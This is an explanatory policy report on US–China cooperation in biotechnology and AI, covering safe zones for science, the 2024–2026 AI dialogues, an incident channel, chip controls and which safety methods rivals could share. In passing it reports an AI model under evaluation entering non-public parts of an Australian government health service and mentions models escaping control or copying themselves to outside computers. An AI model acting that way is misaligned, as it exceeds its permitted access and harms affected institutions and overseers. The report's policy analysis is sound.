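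Chinese companies licensed drugs to foreign companies in more than 150 deals in 2025, with a combined value of over $130 billion, according to China's drug regulator. That total includes payments due only if the drugs succeed, so Chinese companies will probably receive much less. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Western drug companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in Chinese biotechnology.

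Manufacturing also ties the two countries together. The Chinese company WuXi AppTec earned nearly two thirds of its 2024 revenue from American customers. That year BIO, the main American biotechnology trade group, surveyed 124 companies and found that 79% had at least one contract or product involving a Chinese manufacturer. Companies estimated that switching manufacturers could take up to eight years. BIO had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but changing a drug's manufacturer does require new tests and regulatory approval.

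The Trump administration has tried to restrict investment without stopping the purchase of drugs. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury Department proposed adding biotechnology to the sectors covered by the COINS Act, a 2025 law on American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. The proposal would ban some deals and screen others. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that licensing would be exempt. *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* (Barrie, 2026) reports that the proposal would affect many deals in which Americans take a stake in a business. These include the popular "NewCo" arrangement, in which investors form a new company around a Chinese drug and the Chinese developer usually keeps a stake.

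Moolenaar welcomed the proposal, arguing in the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026) that American companies should not strengthen China's industry while laboratories at home, with "higher ethical standards", stand empty. That reasoning makes the exemption for licenses hard to defend, since license fees also pay for Chinese research. The exemption makes more sense as a compromise with companies and patients who want the drugs.

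The exemption may not last. In August 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act (Bergeson, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*, 2026). The bill would also bring licensing deals under review and give the Treasury a year to write the rules, according to KVIA's *If Congress starts reviewing licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem* (2026).

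Trade gives both countries a practical reason to agree on standards. An American buyer needs trial data that the FDA will accept, so a Chinese company that hides a death or fails to get proper consent from patients may lose a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Buyers can demand records and inspections that the US government could not easily obtain. If Washington blocks these sales, it loses some of this influence over how Chinese hospitals run their trials.

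The US and China have no equally large trade in frontier AI, and US controls limit trade in advanced chips, the most obvious candidate. The commercial case for cooperation is therefore stronger in biotechnology, but it depends on each government believing that the trade doesn't leave it dangerously exposed. A country that relied on its rival for essential medicines would have less freedom to act in a crisis, and individual companies have little reason to consider that risk.

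### Safe zones for science

In *Finding Safe Zones for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Valerie Karplus, Granger Morgan and David Victor proposed sorting joint research projects before politicians have to argue about each one. They would judge each field by how much the two countries would gain from working together and by the risk that the work would cause a political fight.

Joint research is safest in fields with large gains and low risk, such as basic biology, genomics and radio astronomy. Work with small gains and high risk, such as quantum encryption, is a poor candidate. The difficult cases combine large gains with high risk. Karplus and colleagues suggest designing these projects so that influential people in both countries benefit and will defend them when relations worsen. Scientists can also lower the risk by changing a project's subject. A joint inquiry into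 the origins of COVID-19 would probably break down in mutual blame, but a program to control future diseases that spread from animals might survive.

Simon and Wagner pay more attention to security in their 2025 proposal for "smart openness". They suggested a green list of fields open to collaboration, an amber list of fields that need safeguards and a red list of prohibited work. Before starting a project, scientists would enter it in a secure register with the names of its partners and funders. Each side would have to give the other comparable access to data and equipment, and officials would review the lists every year. For amber projects, partners could work inside a monitored computer system, and independent reviewers would have about two weeks to check a paper for sensitive details.

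*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) sorts the fields in more detail, according to what harm could result, how likely it is and how severe it would be. A field is green if all three are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or the consequences could be catastrophic. The two proposals treat the most relevant fields as follows.

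| Field | Safe-zones proposal | 2026 smart-openness list |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Large gains, low political risk | Green, apart from synthetic biology |
| Pandemic prevention | Large gains, with a risk that careful design could lower | Green, apart from dangerous pathogens |
| AI | Contested because of its military uses | Red for now, though some theory may move to yellow or green |

The 2026 list has no separate entry for gene editing. Studying how an inherited disease works might count as genomics, which is green; developing a new therapy as biomedical engineering, which is yellow; and redesigning an organism as synthetic biology, which is provisionally red. Scientists would need much finer categories before they could use the list to decide on a CRISPR project.

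A more serious problem is that Wagner and Simon present the yellow category as a middle ground for managed cooperation, but limit it to allies such as Britain and Australia in one part of their brief, and do the same in their table for about half of the yellow fields. China would be excluded from those fields. The 2025 version put some AI methods on the amber list with safeguards, so a US–China project on AI safety might have been possible under that plan but would be barred for now under the later one. These choices may well change, since Wagner and Simon describe the list as a starting point for debate and compiled the table with help from an AI model.

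Many security officials would object to the idea that any field is safe. Basic research can become military technology, and Karplus and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of earth physics that could help to guide missiles. In a 2024 report, the House committee on China argued that academic cooperation conceals a system for transferring American technology to Chinese institutions, including some with defense links. Chinese law also requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, so even an honest scientist may be unable to keep a promise about how others will use the results.

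A register and a list of safe fields can't remove this danger, because they can show who is working with whom but not what happens in a Chinese laboratory after the project ends. The case for them is that a government with limited staff should concentrate on the most dangerous work, and that blocking everything also denies the United States knowledge it can't get elsewhere. This is persuasive for research whose results scientists will publish anyway, since a spy gains little by joining the project, but much less so where the partner would acquire unpublished methods, practical skills or raw data.

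Data restrictions make it hard to keep genomics a safe zone for joint research. Both proposals treat it as one of the best fields for cooperation, in Wagner and Simon's case because its results are already public. But the Justice Department restricts access to the genomes of as few as 101 Americans, and China controls its citizens' genomes under its Biosecurity Law. Scientists can therefore agree that the field is harmless and still be unable to share its data. A workable safe zone would need exemptions from both governments' data rules, which only officials can grant.

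## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and what holds the talks back?

Only officials can exempt a joint project from a data rule or promise another government that their country will hold back an AI model. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. By December 2026, the two governments had also made matching statements about nuclear weapons and agreed to hold a continuing dialogue and open an incident channel. The channel would let either government warn or question the other about a dangerous event. The governments have said very little publicly about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

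### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Both delegations still called the meeting constructive and wanted to keep talking.

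The choice of delegates suggests that the two governments had different aims. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technology and planning agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialist channel for managing risks. The two governments also disagreed about who should write global AI rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, which the United States did not endorse.

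At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announcement and China's official summary both include this statement. This was easy to agree on because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement does not limit AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation.

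The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, but the channel ended with the change of US president in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes the new Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue. The administration's dealings with Beijing on AI mostly concerned chips and computing power, and neither government announced new safety talks until May 2026.

### What changed in 2026

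AI models became much better at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at this that it was at first given only to selected organizations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected similar advances from OpenAI and Google. By May the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix their vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

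This helps explain why a finance minister came to lead talks on AI safety. Bessent already managed economic relations with China. In June he described himself as one of the main officials responsible for AI policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*. He wanted the talks with China to help keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists who threaten both countries.

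An AI company's internal test has also reached a foreign government's computers. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The harm was apparently small, as OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

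Some AI developers were alarmed too. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). These companies could lose sales in a slowdown, which makes their warnings more credible, but a slowdown could also protect them from newer competitors.

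In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

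Party members read *Qiushi* partly to learn which ideas the leadership accepts, so the essay should make it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to raise such fears. But it is not a policy, and it appeared too late to explain why Beijing had agreed to talks in May. It is useful as evidence mainly because it addressed the party, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to publish the warning there if they talked about AI risk only to influence foreigners.

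The new models and incidents may help explain the timing of the talks, but trade may have mattered as much. The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent was already leading, and both presidents wanted those negotiations to go well. The dialogue could therefore end if trade relations worsen.

### Three summits

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19 China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Washington made no matching announcement, though Trump and Bessent discussed the idea in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to set them up while the two countries were competing. Neither side's summary of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China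 Tech Competition*.

In September the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi and Trump met at the White House on September 24. The Business Times reported that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, 2026).

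The White House published the results late the next day. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far more capable than humans.

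Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on November 10. He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they both favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

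### How the two accounts differ

China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The table compares the American and Chinese accounts since September.

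| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What it covers | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange of good practices | Absent from the September summary |
| Military AI | Bessent reports an agreement to keep humans involved | Absent from the Shenzhen summary |
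| Incident channel | Agreed in September; Bessent described it again in November | Absent from the Shenzhen summary |

The White House reported in September that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry and state media continued to call it AI. The name itself matters little, but the difference suggests that an American account of what "both sides" agreed may include more than Beijing would accept.

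The agreement on military AI needs the same caution. Bessent described it in more than one way in a single interview. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. In another, a human must be involved before any "major military operation" starts, which might allow that drone to choose thousands of targets once a commander had approved the operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

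Xi's call for human control fits either version, but it is a recommendation about AI in general, and Xinhua does not present it as an agreement about weapons. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is still the firmer commitment because both governments put it in writing.

### Did the November round take place, and does the channel work?

As of November 17, the two governments had not given a separate date for the November round of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Neither appears to have announced since then that the round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit there would advance the dialogue. Counting that conversation would set a low standard, because two presidents cannot compare methods for testing AI models in part of one meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet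 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is also unproven. In mid-November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. They have not announced who will staff it, what kind of incident calls for a warning, or how the other side should respond to one. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that without agreement on these points, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

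If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital network, much as OpenAI's model entered the Australian service, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers. A quick warning could keep them from retaliating, but the US government would first have to hear about the accident from the company. California's law on reporting incidents to the state is not much help to a Treasury official who needs to warn Beijing within hours. The warning would also need to include some evidence for China to believe it, since a real attacker could claim the intrusion was an accident.

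Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The United States and China also have direct lines between their militaries, but with a poor record. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing refused. Chinese leaders have tended to treat a call as a favor they can withhold to show displeasure, while American officials want calls most when relations are at their worst. An AI channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance to answer it during disputes and practiced with test messages.

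### Chip controls

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. Earlier rules restricted shipments of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

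The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent's department was therefore closing a route to American chips while he prepared to discuss AI risks with the Chinese. An official in charge of both subjects could in theory trade concessions on one for concessions on the other, but Chinese negotiators also face the person restricting their industry.

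Chinese officials have objected to chip controls since the Geneva talks. The Board of Trade that the two governments created in May covers "non-sensitive goods", which excludes advanced chips and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. With few other places to object, Chinese officials are likely to raise the controls in the AI dialogue, where the dispute could displace discussion of safety.

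The American argument for the controls is that they preserve the country's lead in AI, which Bessent calls the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said in May that he doubted the two countries would be holding talks if China were ahead. This is plausible, since a country that is ahead may feel safer talking. But a longer lead also gives the country behind a reason to focus on catching up.

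The controls may also be losing some of their value in negotiations. The most advanced American chip that China can buy under license is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to build their own chips. He thought they were still many years behind, but if they succeed sooner than that, China will concede less in return for an American offer to relax the controls.

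Domestic politics would make such an offer difficult in any case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. China's foreign ministry called the related spying accusations groundless. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that many lawmakers think the current rules are too weak.

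### Accusations of copying

American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation usually breaks the stronger model's terms of service, but it doesn't require hacking, and developers everywhere use the same technique on their own models.

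These accusations make it harder for the two countries to discuss cybersecurity, the subject they most need to talk about. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, distillation, the theft of trade secrets and Chinese hacking of American infrastructure have made the subject especially sensitive. An American company that thinks a competitor is copying its model will not want to explain in detail how it tests that model for hacking skills.

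Copying also gives Washington a reason to care how carefully Chinese companies work. If a distilled model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and its developer releases it as an open-weight model, terrorists could download it. So far, the US has mostly responded by keeping Chinese models out. Days before a technology conference in Wuzhen, China, in November, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order protects federal computers but does not affect what other people do with the models.

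### American reluctance to regulate at home

During his visit to Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance quotes him as refusing to allow strong rules meant to control or suppress the technology. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release so that security agencies can test them.

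This limits what American negotiators can offer. If the United States promised not to release models that failed a certain safety test, China could reasonably ask which law would stop a company from releasing one anyway. The government does have some power over companies' models. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. But an order meant to keep a model from foreigners is a poor precedent for reassuring China.

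China's binding rules mainly cover AI services offered to the public. The most worrying systems may be ones that a company or an army has built but not released, and neither government has much law it could use to enforce a promise about those.

### Is safety a form of containment?

In May Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI safety and "roll those out to the world". Many Americans would find that reassuring, but a Chinese official could hear it as an invitation to accept rules that the leading competitor had written for its own benefit.

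The Asia Society describes two misunderstandings that feed this suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to judge whether it is safe, and people in Washington interpret this as a demand for American technology. American AI companies work closely with their government on security, and people in Beijing conclude that the companies have become part of the American security state. Each country could avoid some of this suspicion by explaining itself better, but some would remain because access to a model can reveal how it works and American companies do work for the Pentagon.

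Beijing tries to protect itself by moving the discussion to forums where Washington has less influence. It promotes the United Nations and organizations of its own design, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. American officials can see this as China's own attempt to write the rules.

There is good evidence that China is not motivated by suspicion alone. The 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese experts and officials wrote for Chinese developers, covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Soon after the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI as promising. This is weaker evidence than the framework, because a state university has reasons to praise a summit that Xi hosted.

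### Who could carry out an agreement?

The Asia Society argues that an "expertise-authority gap" would remain a practical problem even if the two presidents trusted each other. In both governments, the people with power don't have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and those who understand the models have little power. The table shows a simplified version of who does what.

| Task | United States | China |
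|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Energy Department laboratories | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging threats to national security | National Security Agency and several cyber offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Deciding on public release | No settled authority | Cyberspace Administration of China |
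| Negotiating abroad | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't stop a release and is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but including a spy agency in talks with China would be awkward. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff to coordinate the other agencies.

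Chinese diplomats can discuss principles but can't give orders to the security services, the economic planners or the armed forces. China has no direct counterpart to the American center. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. An American official worried about a dangerous model would have trouble knowing which Chinese body to call, and Chinese officials might not know either.

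The Asia Society blames this problem for the end of the Geneva talks. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, so no agency with technical knowledge and authority had a stake in keeping them going. That probably made the talks easier to drop, but it is not the only explanation. The agencies were still weak in 2026, yet the talks resumed once both presidents wanted them. It seems that political will determines whether officials meet, but that they need strong agencies to achieve anything when they do.

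The agreements of 2026 so far fit that view. Two presidents could announce an incident channel in a day, but only agencies can write the thresholds, staff the line around the clock and require companies to report to them. The Asia Society expects a flexible set of arrangements to take at least one to two years to build. Under its proposal, technical bodies would exchange methods, diplomats and security officials would oversee them, and the two countries would start with narrow measures on risks they already recognize. New AI models appear every few months, so the first measures might be out of date before they took effect. An American election could also replace most of the officials who had learned to run them.

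### Do talks mainly help China?

Skeptics worry that China could use the talks to encourage Washington to go slowly while Chinese companies catch up, to learn about American models through exchanges on testing, or to demand chips in return for continuing them. They also worry that Beijing could send diplomats who have no power to bind the army or the security services. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which is not specifically about AI, concludes that the Beijing summit left the strategic competition unchanged and that future meetings should test commitments.

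Skeptics can point to a 2015 agreement in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. China may have used those years to make its hacking harder to detect, which is the kind of gain skeptics expect from an AI agreement.

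No public evidence suggests that China has gained much from the AI talks so far. The United States tightened its chip controls during them, and Trump has refused to slow American companies down. The United States would risk losing time only if it held back in return for promises it couldn't check. Losing secrets is a more immediate risk, because the two countries could soon begin sharing methods for testing models, and officials would have to decide which methods are safe to share. A channel for reporting AI incidents would carry less of both risks. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control, for example, need not reveal how the developer built it.

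### Do Washington's acts contradict its words?

China also has reasons for doubt. In July, while Bessent was preparing Xi's visit to Washington, the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). The order against DeepSeek came shortly before the Wuzhen conference, and the new chip rule came on the day Trump left for Asia. A Chinese official could conclude that the United States wants help with the risks of AI but intends to keep the benefits.

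Bessent responds that keeping humans in charge of military AI is separate from competition, and that the United States wants to "de-risk" its economy, not cut economic ties with China. The new chip rule also extends restrictions that Beijing already knew about. China competes hard too. Xi has threatened to withhold critical minerals that American companies need for chips and weapons, and the Asia Society reports Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure.

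The contradiction matters more for some agreements than for others. The United States and the Soviet Union could use the Moscow hotline without ending their rivalry, which was much of the reason they needed it. China could likewise answer a warning about a runaway AI model while still objecting to chip controls. Persuading China to slow its own AI development would be much harder, because if its government believes the United States wants to keep it behind, it will see the request as part of that plan.

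## What can the two sides tell each other about AI risk without giving away an advantage?

A warning about a runaway AI model could protect both countries, but it also reveals what the sender's models can do. Sharing safety methods raises a similar problem, because a technique that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. Each government has to weigh the danger it would reduce by sharing against the help it would give its rival.

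In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both countries gained from preventing accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

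RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that US officials hesitated to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to launch. Making AI safer could similarly encourage an army to rely on systems that are still not safe enough.

Many AI safety methods also improve the model, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes chatbots better at following instructions. RAND points out that a developer could just as easily use the method to teach Communist Party ideology.

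### From definitions to model internals

The two sides give away the least by sharing definitions of AI risks. A message about "loss of control" is little use if the receiver can't tell whether a model ignored an instruction or copied itself to an outside computer. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions in 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Some definitions are harder to agree on because they imply a duty to act. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, another think tank, proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing frontier AI.

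Incident reports reveal more, since a report that a model broke into a network shows that the model is capable of it. The sender could limit what the report reveals by giving the time, the systems affected and whether the danger was over, but not the technique. Companies in both countries already have to write such reports. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California's law covers stolen model weights (the trained parameters) and loss of control, that New York's sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and that China's frameworks also require rapid reporting. A common form would therefore add little work, though each government would still have to decide which reports to pass on.

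Methods for testing models are riskier to share. A test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use what they find. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A test for biased or false answers carries much less of this risk.

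Test results show what a particular model can do and sometimes reveal weaknesses in its safeguards that an attacker could exploit directly. A government could announce only that the model had passed, but its rival would have little reason to believe this without the details, which are often what the government most wants to keep secret. Chinese officials might also worry that detailed results could show how far behind a company was or suggest that it had used restricted chips.

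Sharing a model's weights means handing over the model. Even research on how models work internally can help a competitor. RAND notes that such research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. But researchers already publish much of this work, so refusing to discuss it in official talks protects only the unpublished part. Governments can agree on standards for protecting weights from theft without sharing the weights.

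### Which safety research is easiest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI models anywhere in the world
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid
- give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software

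They judge two of the areas to be easier for rivals than the other two.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used | Inspectors could learn about chips and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country could shape the rules to favor its companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | A partner could misuse or tamper with them | Harder |
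| Evaluation | Tests of dangerous abilities | Methods could help a rival build those abilities | Harder |

Sharing protocols gives away little advantage because they mostly contain what both sides already know. This also limits their value, since neither side learns much science from them. But each side gets a better idea of how the other will behave, which could matter a great deal in a crisis.

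The four areas are too broad to determine what officials should share. For example, a test for biased answers belongs to one of the harder areas for cooperation, even though sharing it would be nearly harmless. A device that checks how a company uses its chips belongs to an easier area, but designing it could require secret knowledge of the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge these differences when they discuss each area. They assess only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so a harder area could still be the better choice if cooperating there prevented a much larger danger.

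### Where do the two countries' documents agree?

A safe topic for discussion is only useful if both sides care about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. These included laws, technical standards, company reports and two proposals for a Chinese AI law. The researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

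| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks on AI content; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
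| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

The strongest agreement is on fairly ordinary problems, such as unreliable products. Everyone wants to avoid those, so this agreement doesn't show that the two governments would accept the same limits on a powerful model.

The moderate group contains more important topics, but the two countries often use the same words for different aims. Both wanted developers to test their models before release. In American documents, the test was whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon than it already was with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but it treated that information as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass that test by refusing to answer,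 even if a user could get around the refusal.

The two countries also used registration for different purposes. Biden's 2023 order singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power because they might be dangerous, while China's rules singled out services that could influence public opinion. Officials could still exchange practical lessons about running a registration system.

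The study's evidence is old and uneven. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. The sample included only three American company documents, compared with 13 Chinese ones. China has since moved closer to the American concern with weapons in its 2025 safety framework. The study is therefore a better guide to what officials might discuss than to what either government believes today.

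Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different forums for different topics. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would work on the reliability of commercial products, which matters to any company that wants to sell abroad. An industry group that develops labels for AI-generated media would bring in Chinese companies or open a separate dialogue with them. Outside experts would explore newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems.

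This division is sensible because it keeps commercial standards from depending on progress over national security. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of this study and the one on safety research, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. His organization has an interest in finding topics for these dialogues, although both studies describe the limits of their methods.

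### Should talks avoid technical subjects?

RAND suggested in January 2025 that it might be safer for the United States to discuss risk management, incident reporting, thresholds for dangerous behavior and how to run a safety institute than to cooperate on technical work. The United States could also learn from such talks, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

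One objection to secrecy is that it only delays skilled Chinese researchers, who will soon discover most American methods themselves. RAND accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress sped up. That possibility also strengthens the case for sharing safety methods, since developers would have less time to invent their own. RAND's reply is more convincing for techniques that greatly improve a model than for those that mainly stop it from doing harm.

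RAND also recommends starting before the two countries need anything from each other. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while the lack of such contact made sharing harder with China and Pakistan. A RAND paper from May 2026 treats later cooperation as something to plan for in advance. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarizes the RAND paper's premise that keeping future engagement possible serves American interests. A government can accept that premise without trusting China, because preparing for talks commits it to very little.

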